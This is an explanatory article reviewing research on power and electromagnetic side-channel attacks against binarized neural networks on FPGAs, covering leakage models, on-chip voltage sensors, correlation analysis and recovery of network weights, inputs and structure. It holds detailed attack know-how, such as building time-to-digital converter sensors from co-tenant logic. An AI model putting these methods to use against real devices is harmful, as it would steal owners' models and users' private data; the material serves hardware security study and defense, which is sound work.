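# Power and electromagnetic side-channel attacks on binarized neural networks running on FPGAs

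## Binarized networks on FPGAs and what an attacker wants from them

A side-channel attack recovers secret information from a device by measuring physical effects of its operation, such as its power consumption or electromagnetic field. Cryptographers developed these attacks to extract encryption keys from chips whose ciphers were mathematically sound. Researchers have since applied the same methods to neural networks, where the secrets are the trained parameters, the network's layout and users' input data. Several of the early experiments targeted binarized neural networks (BNNs) running on field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs). A BNN's weights take only the values +1 and -1, and an FPGA is a chip whose logic circuits the user configures after manufacture.

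### The arithmetic of a binarized network

A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. A neuron multiplies each input by a number, called the weight of that connection, and adds up the products and a constant called the bias. It then passes the total through a fixed function to get its output, or activation, which becomes an input to the next layer. During training, a program adjusts the weights and biases until the network classifies labeled examples well. Inference is the later use of the trained network on new inputs, and the attacks take place during inference.

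Ordinary networks store each weight as a 32-bit floating-point number or, in compact versions, as an 8-bit integer. In *Binarized Neural Networks*, Courbariaux, Hubara and colleagues (2016) trained networks that keep only the sign of each weight and activation, +1 if the number is zero or more and -1 otherwise. This reduced accuracy only slightly on small image benchmarks. One of these, MNIST, contains 28×28 grayscale images of handwritten digits and recurs throughout the side-channel literature. Two versions of their binarized network misclassified 0.96% and 1.40% of the MNIST test images, compared with 0.94% for an unbinarized network.

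Binarization saves hardware by replacing each multiplier with an XNOR gate. A 1 bit represents +1 and a 0 bit represents -1, so the product of two values is +1 when their bits agree and -1 when they differ, which matches the XNOR truth table. To sum n products, a circuit applies XNOR to each pair of bits and counts the ones in the result, an operation called popcount. If p pairs agree, n - p pairs differ, and the sum is p - (n - p) = 2p - n.

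The activations (+1, -1, +1, +1) and weights (+1, +1, -1, +1) are written as the bits 1011 and 1101. Their XNOR is 1001, which has p = 2 ones, so the sum is 2·2 - 4 = 0. Multiplying the original values pairwise and adding the products gives the same result, +1 - 1 - 1 + 1 = 0.

Umuroglu, Fraser and colleagues (2016) measured how much hardware this shortcut saves in *FINN*, a framework for generating BNN circuits for FPGAs. A unit that counts and accumulates 128 bits used 376 lookup tables, the basic logic cells of an FPGA, while the equivalent with signed addition used 759. BNNs usually rescale each sum with constants learned in training (batch normalization) and then take its sign. Since only the sign is kept, FINN replaces both steps with a check of whether the sum exceeds a threshold t, or equivalently whether p exceeds (t + n)/2. This check uses 6 lookup tables. An attacker who wants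 to copy such a neuron needs one bit per connection and one threshold.

The first layer is usually an exception because its inputs are pixels, typically integers from 0 to 255, and only its weights are binary. Multiplying a pixel by +1 or -1 means adding or subtracting it, so pixels of 200, 10, 0 and 255 with the weights from the example above give 200 + 10 - 0 + 255 = 465. Courbariaux and colleagues did not consider the wider inputs a major problem, because the first layer of an image network is often its smallest. The layer still matters to an attacker because it is the only one that combines the raw image with weights, and its sums are many bits wide, while the products in later layers are single bits. Designers can also binarize the image, as Umuroglu and colleagues did for their MNIST networks.

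### Three ways to build the accelerator

An FPGA contains a large grid of lookup tables, each of which can implement any logic function of a few input bits. It also contains flip-flops, blocks of memory and configurable wiring. Each flip-flop holds one bit from one clock tick to the next, and designers group flip-flops into registers. A designer describes a circuit in a hardware language, and the vendor's software compiles the description into a bitstream, a file that configures these parts.

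BNNs suit FPGAs because XNOR gates and counters map directly onto lookup tables. For one large FPGA, Umuroglu and colleagues estimated a peak of 66 trillion binary operations per second, about 16 times the rate for 8-bit arithmetic. Binarization also saves memory, which matters as much as speed. The parameters of the image classifier AlexNet take up 7.4 MB when binarized, compared with 50 MB at 8 bits, so they fit entirely in the chip's own memory. These savings are smaller than they appear, because in Umuroglu and colleagues' MNIST experiments a BNN needed 2 to 11 times as many parameters and operations to match the accuracy of a floating-point network.

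BNNs can be implemented on FPGAs as quite different circuits, and the differences matter a great deal to an attacker. Most of the experiments use one of three designs.

In *MaskedNet*, Dubey, Cammarota and Aysu (2020) built a digit classifier with three hidden layers of 1,024 neurons each and an output layer of ten. All the neurons share one tree of adders. For each neuron in the first layer, the circuit passes each of the 784 pixels through unchanged or negates it, depending on the weight, and feeds the results into the tree. The tree adds them in pairs, then adds the pair sums, until one total remains after ten levels. Registers between the levels let a new neuron's inputs enter the tree every clock cycle while earlier sums are still in progress. The network has 3,082 neurons, which fits the reported figure of roughly 3,000 cycles per image. Neurons in later layers have 1,024 one-bit inputs,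 but the tree takes only 784 values, so lookup tables first combine the inputs with their weights into 512 two-bit sums.

Convolutional networks slide a small grid of weights, the kernel, across the image and compute one sum at each position. The accelerator in *Power Side-Channel Attacks on BNN Accelerators in Remote FPGAs* (Moini, Tian and colleagues, 2020) uses a 3×3 kernel and a line buffer, which is a shift register arranged in three rows of 28 pixels, the width of an MNIST image. On each clock cycle, one new pixel enters, every stored pixel moves along one place, and the last pixel of each row passes to the start of the next. The three rightmost places in each row together hold a 3×3 window of the image, and an adder tree adds or subtracts those nine pixels within the same cycle to produce one output value. One kernel takes 784 cycles, and the first layer of the network has 64 kernels.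 Only nine pixels contribute to the sum in each cycle, and they change in a fixed, predictable order.

FINN builds a dataflow pipeline in which each layer has its own engine, which starts as soon as the previous engine produces output. Each engine contains P processing elements, which act as hardware neurons, and each element handles S inputs at once. A layer with X neurons and Y inputs rarely fits on the chip in full, so the engine works through its weights in blocks of P by S. This is called folding, and the layer takes (X/P)·(Y/S) cycles. For example, a layer of six neurons with four inputs each takes (6/3)·(4/2) = 4 cycles on an engine with three processing elements that each handle two inputs at once.

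Folding can change how many operations a circuit performs at once without changing the network it runs. Umuroglu and colleagues built the same small MNIST classifier twice. The fast version classified 12.3 million images per second and took 16 cycles to compute a hidden layer of 256 neurons with 256 inputs each, or 4,096 binary products per cycle. The slow version classified 12,200 images per second and spread the same layer over 16,384 cycles, or four products per cycle. An attacker who wants to isolate the effect of a few weights faces very different problems in the two versions. Even in the slow version, all the layers run at the same time, a complication that the shared adder tree lacks. Lomet, Salvador and colleagues (2025) point out in *Side-Channel Extraction of Dataflow AI Accelerator Hardware Parameters* that once such a pipeline has filled, its stages process different data, and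 a measurement of the whole chip mixes their signals.

### Why the pairing attracts attackers, and what stands in their way

Trained weights are worth stealing because good training data and long training runs cost money. A stolen copy also helps an attacker craft inputs that fool the original, and it may leak information about the training data. These motives apply to any network, but BNNs on FPGAs attract particular attention for narrower technical reasons.

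An accelerator whose weights do not fit on the chip must fetch them from external memory, and someone monitoring the connecting wires can learn from the traffic. Researchers have recovered the layer sizes of a convolutional network from its memory access pattern alone, even though the weights were encrypted. Dubey and colleagues note that a BNN held entirely inside the FPGA has no such traffic, and they assumed a design that also runs in constant time, so that its timing does not leak information. Neither precaution prevents leakage through power, because the circuit still has to switch its registers and adders, and the current it draws to do so depends on the data.

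Binary weights also help the attacker because each has only two possible values. In the usual attack on weights, the attacker guesses a few of them, predicts how power would vary if the guess were right, and compares the prediction with measurements. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026), a survey, rates such attacks as especially effective against quantized and binary networks because there are fewer values to try. In the adder tree of Dubey and colleagues, a register after the second level holds a sum that depends on four weights. These have 2^4 = 16 possible combinations, compared with 2^32, or about 4.3 billion, for four 8-bit weights.

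This comparison somewhat overstates the attacker's advantage. When a circuit handles one weight at a time, an attacker can easily try all 256 values of an 8-bit weight, so binarization helps most when the hardware sums several products before storing a result. Even then, the advantage shrinks quickly at deeper levels of the adder tree. A register after level k depends on 2^k weights, which gives 4 guesses at the first level, 16 at the second, 256 at the third and 65,536 at the fourth. By the fifth level, the binary tree also requires 2^32 guesses. The attacker therefore needs a register near the tree's inputs, where few weights have been combined.

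BNNs are attractive for small devices with tight energy budgets, such as cameras and sensors, which an attacker can buy, steal or open. On an FPGA that several parties share, an attacker may not need physical access, because someone who controls another part of the chip can build a supply-voltage sensor there from the same kind of configurable logic that runs the network.

The signal available to an attacker is small because a binary product occupies one bit, and a change in one bit moves very little charge. Even in the first layer, where the data are whole pixels, Wei, Luo and colleagues (2018) found in *I Know What You See* that the raw voltage across their measuring resistor was only a few millivolts, about the level of the noise, so they needed an amplifier.

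The other difficulty is parallelism, because when many units switch in the same cycle, the attacker measures their total power and has to find one unit's contribution in it. Brosch, Probst and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Parallelism in Vector-Multiplication Units on Correlation Power Analysis*, simulated rows of identical units that receive the same input but hold different weights, with no outside noise. They computed a signal-to-noise ratio, the variance of the attacked unit's power divided by the variance of everything else, and found that it approached zero beyond 16 units. This trend is expected, since if the units' power varied independently and by equal amounts, the ratio for k units would be 1/(k - 1), or 1/15 for 16 units. Brosch and colleagues used eight-bit weights but argue that the effect of parallelism does not depend on bit width.

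An attack can still succeed when the signal-to-noise ratio is near zero, but the attacker must collect more traces to average out the noise. Dubey and colleagues used tens of thousands of measurements to extract weights from a tree that adds 784 pixels at once. It seems that binarization reduces the computation needed for each guess, while the parallel hardware it makes possible increases the number of measurements needed to test that guess. Whether binarization makes an attack easier or harder overall depends on the circuit.

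### What attackers want, and what they know beforehand

An attacker may want to learn a network's structure, its weights or its inputs. Lomet and colleagues divide structure into the model architecture (the number, type and size of its layers) and the hardware architecture (such as its folding or numerical precision). They treat knowledge of the hardware architecture as the basis for the other attacks, because an attacker who does not know which operations share a clock cycle cannot predict the power consumption of any of them. Most attacks on weights or inputs assume the attacker already has this knowledge.

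The first-layer sum combines weights and input pixels, so an attacker who knows either can test guesses about the other. A device's owner is well placed to steal the weights because they can feed it any image they like. An attacker who wants the input is more often an outsider after someone else's data. Wei and colleagues describe a case in which encryption alone does not protect that data, because a medical image stays encrypted only until it is inside the accelerator, which must decrypt it to process it. Neither their attack nor that of Moini and colleagues requires the weights.

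An attacker's access to the chip determines what measuring equipment they can use. Someone with physical access can attach an oscilloscope to the power supply or hold a probe over the chip. This could be the owner or a thief, but Wei and colleagues had insiders in mind, either employees of the company that hosts the accelerator or members of the team that designed it, who might also hide a power-monitoring circuit in the hardware. Wei and colleagues distinguish a passive attacker, who can only take measurements while the chip processes the victim's images, from an active one, who had earlier access and recorded how the chip responds to images the attacker chose.

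A co-tenant is a customer whose circuit runs on the same FPGA as the victim's, logically separate from it but sharing its power supply. Moini and colleagues also consider untrusted circuit blocks. Designers often buy ready-made blocks from other companies and place them beside their own logic, and such a block could contain a hidden sensor. Etim, Erol and Szefer (2026), in *ML-Assisted Power Side-Channel Attacks on ML Accelerators in Shared FPGAs*, argue that even a crude result can do harm. A co-tenant who learns only whether a medical image is classified as "malignant" or "benign" has violated the patient's privacy.

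The assumptions behind the individual studies differ enough that their results are hard to compare without them.

| Study | Attacker's position | What the attacker knows or controls | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dubey and colleagues | Physical access or a remote power monitor | The accelerator design and the inputs | Weights and biases |
| Brosch and colleagues | Physical access | Can choose inputs; knows neither structure nor weights at the outset | A copy of the network |
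| Wei and colleagues | Insider or member of the design team | Network structure and image size, but not the weights | Input image |
| Moini and colleagues | Co-tenant or untrusted circuit block | Neither weights nor outputs; the victim must process the same image many times | Input image |
| Etim and colleagues | Co-tenant | Network architecture and, ideally, its mapping onto the circuit | Input image or its class |
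| Lomet and colleagues | Sensor on the same chip, synchronized with the victim's clock | The design framework, the model and the list of possible configurations | Folding and number precision |

Some of these assumptions are reasonable, since many accelerators use published architectures and public design tools. Others are harder to accept, particularly the assumption that the accelerator processes the same image repeatedly. Moini and colleagues justify it with the example of surveillance video, where successive frames may barely change.

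### Who shares a cloud FPGA today

The co-tenant is the most alarming of these attackers because the attack needs no contact with the device, but it has the fewest opportunities at present. Amazon has rented out FPGAs since it introduced its F1 machines. AWS, its cloud division, says the FPGAs in these machines "are dedicated to the instance", so each customer got whole chips. Moini and colleagues ran their attack on F1, but they had to place victim and attacker side by side in their own rented FPGA, which they describe as an approximation of a multi-tenant setting.

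F1 no longer exists; AWS set its retirement for December 20, 2025. Its successor, F2, follows the same single-tenant policy. AWS's *Amazon EC2 F2 Instances* lists machines with one, two or eight whole FPGAs. AWS splits each F2 chip into two partitions, but only one is for the customer, and the other, the shell, holds Amazon's management logic. Etim and colleagues confirm that AWS assigns each FPGA to a single tenant at a time in both generations, and they concede that their scenario is "not yet directly realizable" there.

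The rest of the market shows little sign of change. Amazon is still expanding F2, which it brought to Frankfurt, Tokyo, Seoul and central Canada in November 2025 (AWS, 2025). Microsoft is leaving the business. It stopped selling reservations for its FPGA machines, the NP-series, in April 2026, advises customers against new deployments, and will switch off the remaining machines on May 31, 2027. Alibaba and the smaller provider VMAccel also rent out FPGAs, according to Gust, Anzai and colleagues (2026), whose system, *Proteus*, lets applications from several tenants share a pool of different FPGAs. They contrast this pooling with earlier studies that concentrate on dividing a single chip among users, in time or in space. Dividing an expensive chip makes sense because a single customer who uses only half of it leaves the rest idle.

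Co-tenancy on a commercial cloud FPGA therefore remains a research scenario. An attack through an untrusted circuit block does not depend on any provider's policy. A company that places a purchased block next to its own BNN gives the block's designer a circuit on the same chip, whether the FPGA is in a data center or a camera.

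## How computation shows up in power and electromagnetic traces

### From a switching bit to a change in power

Nearly all digital chips, FPGAs included, use CMOS transistors, and these draw most of their data-dependent current when they switch. A wire inside the chip behaves like a tiny capacitor. When the bit on the wire goes from 0 to 1, current from the supply charges it, and when the bit goes back to 0 the charge drains away. A wire that keeps its value draws almost nothing. Sanjaya, Jayasena and Mishra (2025), in *Application-Specific Power Side-Channel Attacks and Countermeasures*, give the standard formula for this dynamic power:

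P = α · C · V² · f

C is the capacitance, V the supply voltage and f the switching frequency. The activity factor α is the share of the circuit that switches. In a finished accelerator, C and f are fixed and V barely changes, but α varies from one clock cycle to the next because it depends on which bits flip, and therefore on the data.

Chips also draw static power, which comes from a small current that flows even when nothing switches. Static power has grown as transistors have shrunk, and Sanjaya and colleagues cite an attack that used it to recover a key of AES, the standard encryption cipher, from an FPGA. The attacks on BNNs rely on dynamic power.

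In an FPGA design, combinational logic such as an adder responds as soon as its inputs change, while a register takes a new value only at a clock edge. Dubey and colleagues targeted registers because they account for a large share of the power, especially in FPGAs. Registers are also easier to predict because each bit flips at most once per cycle, whereas a wire inside an adder may flip several times before it settles, depending on small delays that the attacker doesn't know. All the registers on one clock change together, so their effect appears at a predictable point in the trace.

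Some attacks target logic other than registers. The nine-pixel adder tree studied by Moini and colleagues contains no registers, and it switches more when pixel values are larger. For a similar line-buffer design, Wei and colleagues used the chip vendor's power estimator and found that the convolution unit consumed more than 80% of the total power. The coarse relationship between pixel values and switching is enough to tell bright pixels from a dark background, but recovering individual weights usually requires a more exact prediction of the switching.

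### Leakage models

A leakage model is a formula that turns data into a predicted power value. The two most common models count bits. The Hamming weight of a value is its number of 1 bits, so 10110010 has a Hamming weight of 4. The Hamming distance between two values is the number of positions at which they differ, which is 5 for 10110010 and 11011001.

Hamming distance suits registers because only the bits that change draw current. If a register loads the value it already holds, the distance is zero, however many ones it contains. Hamming weight works when each new value replaces zero, because the distance from zero is the number of ones. Attackers also fall back on Hamming weight when they don't know the previous value.

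*High-Fidelity Model Extraction Attacks via Remote Power Monitors* (Dubey, Karabulut and colleagues, 2022) applies the Hamming-distance model to a BNN circuit that adds one weighted pixel per cycle to a running total. Suppose the total is 200 and the next pixel is 10. A weight of +1 changes the register from 200 to 210, flipping three bits, while a weight of -1 changes it to 190, flipping five. The model therefore predicts different power consumption for the two possible weights, given the same known pixel.

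Modeling a pipelined adder tree requires tracking more values, because each register holds a sum for one neuron in one cycle and for another neuron in the next. Dubey and colleagues wrote a simulator that computes the Hamming distance between each register's old and new values in every cycle, then adds up these distances across the tree.

Both models ignore differences between bit flips. A change from 0 to 1 can draw a different amount of current than a change from 1 to 0, and a long wire has more capacitance than a short one. Sanjaya and colleagues describe a refinement, the switching distance, that counts a rising bit as 1 and a falling bit as 1 - d, where the attacker estimates d for the device. The simpler models often work anyway, because the statistical test only requires the prediction to rise and fall roughly with the real power.

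### How current becomes a voltage drop

Current reaches the transistors through the power distribution network, which consists of a voltage regulator on the circuit board, the board's wiring, the chip package and a mesh of metal inside the chip, with capacitors along the way to store charge. *Remote Attacks on FPGA Hardware* (Gnad, 2020) describes two ways this network lowers the voltage as current flows through it. Its resistance R causes a drop of I·R, proportional to the current I. Its inductance L causes a drop of L·di/dt, proportional to how quickly the current changes, so a sudden burst of activity can lower the voltage even if the average current is modest.

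The regulator can't correct these drops in time. Common switched-mode regulators operate below about 2 MHz, while FPGA accelerators run at tens or hundreds of megahertz. Between corrections, the capacitors supply the extra charge and the voltage sags slightly. On a board with a 1-volt supply, Moini and colleagues measured drops of up to about 6 millivolts during a convolution. The drop is greatest near the active logic, but the rest of the chip shares the same power network, and they could still recover images with a sensor on the far side of the chip.

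The power distribution network also spreads the signal from each clock cycle into later ones. Wei and colleagues model it as a resistor-capacitor filter. In each cycle, the measured signal rises sharply and then decays as e^(-t/RC), where RC is the filter's time constant. If RC equaled one clock period, about 37% of a cycle's signal would remain one period later and 14% after two. Wei and colleagues therefore had to estimate and subtract what remained from earlier cycles before they could assign power to single cycles.

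### Instruments outside the chip

Attackers traditionally measure a chip's current by placing a small resistor, called a shunt, in its supply line. An oscilloscope records the voltage across the shunt, which equals the current times the resistance. Wei and colleagues used a 1-ohm shunt and took 2.5 billion samples per second. Dubey and colleagues used a 10-milliohm shunt, across which a one-milliampere change in current produces a change of only 10 microvolts, compared with one millivolt across a 1-ohm shunt. They needed amplifiers. They sampled at 250 MHz while the accelerator ran at 24 MHz, which gave about ten samples per clock cycle.

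Fast sampling matters less if the instrument shares the victim's clock. Most of the useful signal arrives just after the clock edge, so one well-timed sample per cycle can be enough. When measuring from outside the chip, Moini and colleagues took one sample at each rising edge.

A shunt measures the current drawn by everything on its supply line, including logic unrelated to the attack. A near-field electromagnetic probe can be more selective because nearby currents contribute much more to its signal than distant ones. The probe is typically a small coil of wire, in which a changing magnetic field induces a voltage. *SoK* (Horváth, Lauret and colleagues, 2024), a systematic review of physical attacks on neural networks, explains that moving charges create these changing fields and that an antenna can pick them up near the chip or at a distance.

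An attacker can move the coil over the chip to look for a position where the target's signal is strong relative to the rest. This may help against an accelerator whose many units switch at once, since a shunt measures only the sum of their currents. It helps less if the units are close together or the package keeps the coil far from the silicon. After finding a good position, the attacker has to hold the coil there, because moving it changes the signal. The leakage models and statistics are the same as for power.

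### Sensors inside the chip

A sensor built from the FPGA's own logic can detect these voltage drops because logic slows down when the voltage falls. The two common types are ring oscillators and time-to-digital converters (TDCs).

A ring oscillator is a loop with an odd number of inverters, so its output keeps flipping between 0 and 1. A lower voltage makes it flip more slowly. A counter records how many oscillations occur in a fixed time, which makes the sensor slow. If the ring oscillates at 500 MHz and the accelerator runs at 100 MHz, the counter records five oscillations per clock cycle. A 1% slowdown changes that by 0.05, which a whole-number count can't register. The slowdown takes about 100 oscillations, or 20 clock cycles, to change the count by one, and a line buffer would have advanced by 20 pixels in that time.

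Gnad cites a ring-oscillator design that reached only 8 million samples per second on a chip capable of running at 600 MHz. Ring oscillators are still fast enough for some targets, such as RSA, which takes many cycles to process each key bit. *Programmable RO (PRO)* (2021) cites an attack that used them to reveal an RSA private key. Ring oscillators are also harder to use in the cloud because AWS rejects designs that contain combinational loops, although *Securing Cloud FPGAs Against Power Side-Channel Attacks* (2023) describes a variant that passes this check.

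A TDC measures how far a signal travels in a fixed time. Moini and colleagues built theirs from an adjustable delay followed by a chain of 256 carry stages, the fast built-in logic that an FPGA normally uses to pass carries from one digit of an addition to the next. A measurement works as follows:

1. A rising clock edge enters the adjustable delay and then the carry chain. Each stage outputs 0 until the edge reaches it and 1 afterwards.
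2. At the next rising edge, 256 flip-flops record the outputs of all the stages simultaneously.
3. The number of ones in this record shows how far the first edge got.
4. If the victim's activity has lowered the voltage, the edge has traveled more slowly and reached fewer stages, so the count of ones is lower.

The sensor produces a new reading every clock cycle. Its precision depends on the delay between neighboring stages, which Moini and colleagues put at roughly 5 to 25 picoseconds, depending on the FPGA. (They call the count the "Hamming weight" of the sample. Here the term refers to a voltage reading and has nothing to do with the leakage model for the victim's data.)

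In Gnad's calibration of a similar sensor, the signal has half a clock period to travel, or 5 nanoseconds at 100 MHz. It takes about 4.7 nanoseconds to reach the first recorded stage and 11.7 picoseconds for each stage after that, so it passes about 25 stages. If a voltage drop lengthens every delay by 1%, it passes only about 21. Most of that change comes from the initial part of the path, which has no flip-flops but also slows down.

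A longer initial delay makes the sensor more sensitive but slower. In Gnad's experiments with an AES circuit, the readings varied over 15 steps when the sensor ran at 24 MHz and only 6 steps at 96 MHz. An oscilloscope trace of the same circuit spanned about 120 levels.

The attacker must also calibrate the initial delay. If it is too long, the signal never reaches the recorded stages, and if it is too short, the signal passes them all. In both cases the sensor misses small voltage changes. *Securing Cloud FPGAs Against Power Side-Channel Attacks* adds that the output shifts with temperature and manufacturing variation. The initial delays of eight identical sensors on one of Gnad's chips differed by up to 0.25 nanoseconds, or about 21 stages. These constant offsets don't matter when the attacker only compares readings from one sensor, and filtering can remove slow drift.

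### Testing a guess against many traces

To test a guess about a secret, the attacker runs the victim many times with different known data. For run i, the leakage model and the guess together give a predicted power h_i, and the instrument gives a measurement t_i at some chosen instant. The Pearson correlation coefficient measures how closely the two sets of numbers follow a straight line:

r = Σ(h_i - h̄)(t_i - t̄) / √[Σ(h_i - h̄)² · Σ(t_i - t̄)²]

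The bars denote averages over all runs, and r lies between -1 and +1. Adding a constant to the measurements, or multiplying them by a positive constant, leaves r unchanged, so the attacker doesn't need to know how many millivolts a bit flip changes the measurement by. A negative r can be as informative as a positive one. With a TDC, for example, more power means a lower count. The attacker usually computes r for every guess at every instant in the trace and looks for a guess that stands out at a plausible time.

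Even a wrong guess rarely gives an r of exactly zero, because noise produces some correlation by chance, typically about 1/√n for n traces. Chance alone would exceed the 99.99% confidence threshold, approximately ±3.9/√n, only once in 10,000 tests. As the attacker collects more traces, this threshold shrinks while the correlation for a correct guess settles at a stable value, so even a weak correlation will eventually cross it.

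A wrong guess can cross this threshold by chance. An attacker who tests 16 guesses at 1,000 instants performs 16,000 tests, and one or two of them should cross it this way. A wrong guess can also have a real correlation with the traces if it predicts some of the same bit flips as the right one. Crossing the threshold therefore doesn't mean that a guess is right with 99.99% probability. A peak is convincing if it occurs when the target operation runs, persists as traces accumulate and clearly exceeds the peaks of competing guesses.

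The correlations can be tiny. In Dubey and colleagues' attack on the adder tree, the correct guess crossed the 99.99% threshold after about 45,000 traces. By the approximation above, its correlation was then about 0.018. The prediction therefore accounted for about 0.03% of the variation in the measurements, which is the square of the correlation (r²).

### Noise and the number of traces

The number of traces an attack needs depends mainly on the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), the variance of the signal divided by the variance of the noise. If the leakage model is accurate, the correlation r between predicted and measured leakage satisfies r² = SNR/(1 + SNR), so r is approximately √SNR when the signal is weak. Setting r equal to the detection threshold gives a rough estimate of the number of traces required, n ≈ 15/SNR. An SNR of 0.01 requires about 1,500 traces, and an SNR of 0.001 about 15,000.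 The attack needs more traces if the leakage model is poor or if the same operation doesn't line up in time across the traces.

Some of the noise is electronic and varies randomly from run to run. If the attacker repeats the same input N times and averages the traces, the variance of this noise falls by a factor of N. When the input is secret, averaging repeated runs is often the only option. Moini and colleagues averaged 10 runs for measurements outside the chip and 100 for the TDC on the same board.

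Averaging doesn't remove the power of other units that process the same input, because their activity repeats along with the target's. An attacker trying to recover the weights can vary the input so that the other units' power also varies and partly cancels out in the correlation, but an attacker trying to recover a secret image can't, because the image is the input.

There doesn't seem to be a fixed ratio between the number of traces an attack needs with an on-chip TDC and with an oscilloscope. Dubey, Karabulut and colleagues compared the two on the same BNN circuit. The correct guess crossed the 99.99% threshold after 400 oscilloscope traces and 25,000 TDC traces, which is 62.5 times as many. Gnad found a much smaller gap with the AES circuit, where the strongest correlation was about -0.3 with the oscilloscope and -0.2 with the TDC. Because the required number of traces varies with 1/r²,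 this implies a factor of only about 2.3. The two studies used different victim circuits and boards, and Gnad's oscilloscope was probably at a disadvantage because a jumper bypassed the board's shunt resistor.

The BNN trace counts also depend on an amplified signal. The signal from a single multiply-accumulate unit was too weak, so Dubey, Karabulut and colleagues placed 256 copies of the unit on the chip. Identical units reinforce the signal, whereas parallel units with different weights would obscure one another. If all the copies switch identically and the noise stays the same, 256 copies multiply the signal by 256 and its variance by 65,536. On those assumptions, attacking one unit would take tens of millions of oscilloscope traces or more than a billion TDC traces. Dubey, Karabulut and colleagues expect the attack to work with fewer copies and more traces. That may be true in principle,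 but 25,000 traces is not a realistic estimate for one ordinary unit.

The board also affects how clearly computation shows up in the traces. Researchers often use boards designed for side-channel experiments, which have a convenient connection to the chip's power supply. Moini and colleagues' first board also lacked the capacitors that would normally smooth the voltage. Dubey and colleagues acknowledge that their platform had little noise and that attacks in a real setting would require more traces.

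### One trace, many traces and profiles

Correlation is one of three broad ways to use traces. Another is simple power analysis, in which the attacker inspects one or a few traces directly, often by eye. Gnad's oscilloscope trace of AES shows ten similar patterns, one per round, each with five smaller peaks, one per clock cycle. Simple power analysis works best for large differences, such as the boundary between two operations, and is less suited to finding a single binary weight among hundreds of simultaneous additions.

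Differential and correlation attacks combine many traces to find effects too small to see in a single one. The original differential method sorts the traces into two groups by a predicted bit and compares their average power, while correlation uses the full range of predicted values. In *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Embedded Neural Networks*, Méndez Real and Salvador (2021) class correlation analysis as a special case of differential analysis, which is why Dubey and colleagues call their attack differential power analysis (DPA) even though it uses the Pearson coefficient. The electromagnetic equivalent is correlation electromagnetic analysis (CEMA).

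Profiling replaces the assumed leakage model with a learned one. The attacker first records traces from a device they control, using known data, and builds a statistical description, or template, of the trace that each value tends to produce. During the attack, they look for the template that best matches the victim's trace. Templates can capture effects that a count of bit flips misses, and the attack may need far fewer traces from the victim.

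Méndez Real and Salvador describe the profiling stage as requiring an exact copy of the system, full knowledge of the network's implementation and full control over its inputs. Horváth and colleagues also list an identical profiling device among the attacker's general capabilities. A correlation attack on the weights doesn't need such a device, but it needs a good leakage model and known inputs. Profiles may also transfer poorly from one chip to another, particularly with time-to-digital converters (TDCs), given how much Gnad's eight sensors varied within a single chip.

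## Recovering the structure of the network

An attacker usually needs to know the network's structure before recovering its weights, because the leakage model depends on which inputs a neuron adds up and when. In every attack on weights that Horváth and colleagues reviewed, the attacker either recovered the architecture first or was assumed to know it already.

The structure also has some value on its own. Many products use a standard architecture with publicly available weights, so an attacker who identifies the architecture may be able to download a working substitute. If the network is custom, knowing its structure saves the attacker much of the design work. *Stealing Neural Network Structure through Remote FPGA Side-channel Analysis*, by Zhang, Yasaei and colleagues, cites an estimate that a brute-force search for the structure of VGG16, a widely used image classifier, would face 5.4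 trillion possibilities.

### How layers show up in a trace

Layers are easiest to see when an accelerator computes them one at a time, as in the accelerator that Zhang and colleagues attacked. Before each layer, the FPGA waits for a processor to load the layer's settings and weights into external memory, and power consumption drops while it waits. These pauses mark the layer boundaries, and counting the periods of higher power between them gives the number of layers. A BNN that keeps all its weights on the chip doesn't need to load them, so its boundaries may be harder to find.

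Layer types differ in the operations they perform and the order in which they read data. Fully connected and convolutional layers multiply and add, while a pooling layer typically keeps the largest value in each small region of its input, which only requires comparisons. Within a layer, the duration and power consumption reflect the number of operations. Zhang and colleagues count the multiply-and-add operations as follows:

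- Fully connected layer: N_in · N_out
- Convolutional layer: W² · F² · D_in · D_out

N_in is the number of inputs, N_out is the number of neurons, W is the width of the output, and F is the width of the kernel. D_in and D_out are the numbers of input and output channels. The red, green and blue parts of a photograph, for example, are channels.

Very different layers can perform the same number of operations. With 3×3 kernels, a layer with a 16×16 output, 16 input channels and 32 output channels performs 1,179,648 operations, and so does a layer with an 8×8 output, 32 input channels and 64 output channels. This happens often because designers tend to double the number of channels when they halve the width and height of the image.

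Attackers narrow the search by assuming that the network has a conventional design. They usually consider only square kernels with odd widths, and they assume that the kernel moves one or two pixels at a time. They can also rule out combinations in which one layer's output doesn't fit the next layer's input.

Horváth and colleagues tested the assumption that kernels are square on a commercial Xilinx accelerator, which runs quantized rather than binarized networks. They recorded electromagnetic traces while the accelerator applied a 1×4 kernel and then a 2×2 kernel to a 224×224 image. With a step of one pixel and no padding, these kernels require 198,016 and 198,916 multiplications, a difference of less than 0.5%. The averaged traces looked almost the same apart from a slight difference in length, so an attacker who considered only square kernels could easily pick the wrong one.

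A 3×4 kernel and a 4×3 kernel both require exactly 7,800 multiplications on a 28×28 image, but their traces were still distinguishable. A trace evidently depends on more than the operation count, and an attacker who has profiled unusual kernels in advance may be able to recognize them.

Attackers on ordinary networks have to work out which activation function each layer uses, often from its execution time. Binarization normally removes this step because the hidden layers of a BNN use the sign function. According to Horváth and colleagues, some attacks on BNNs simplify the problem further by considering only convolutional and pooling layers. That restriction would exclude the fully connected digit classifier that Dubey and colleagues attacked.

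### Theft from layer-by-layer accelerators

Zhang and colleagues tested how much of a network's structure an attacker can recover without physical access. They placed 20 ring oscillators as sensors beside the accelerator on the small FPGA of a ZedBoard development board. The sensors are slow, but each layer runs long enough for them to track. The team trained classifiers on traces from 30 variants of AlexNet, then attacked AlexNet itself, VGG16 and a five-layer fully connected network, none of which was binarized.

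The first task was to separate layers from pauses. Classifying each sensor reading individually was correct only 61.83% of the time, but a majority vote over 300 consecutive readings raised this to 96.57%. Other classifiers then identified the type of each layer and its settings, such as kernel size and number of neurons. The complete attack recovered 100% of the elements of the fully connected network, 91.43% of those of AlexNet and 94.52% of those of VGG16. The VGG16 figure includes corrections to combinations that broke the design rules.

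A few wrong settings can reduce a reconstructed network's accuracy. Zhang and colleagues made four mistakes when they reconstructed AlexNet, all in layer settings. They trained the original and the reconstruction on the same 200 image classes. The original's first choice was correct for 31% of test images, compared with 24% for the reconstruction. The gap was smaller when any of the top five choices counted, with 57% for the original and 55% for the reconstruction.

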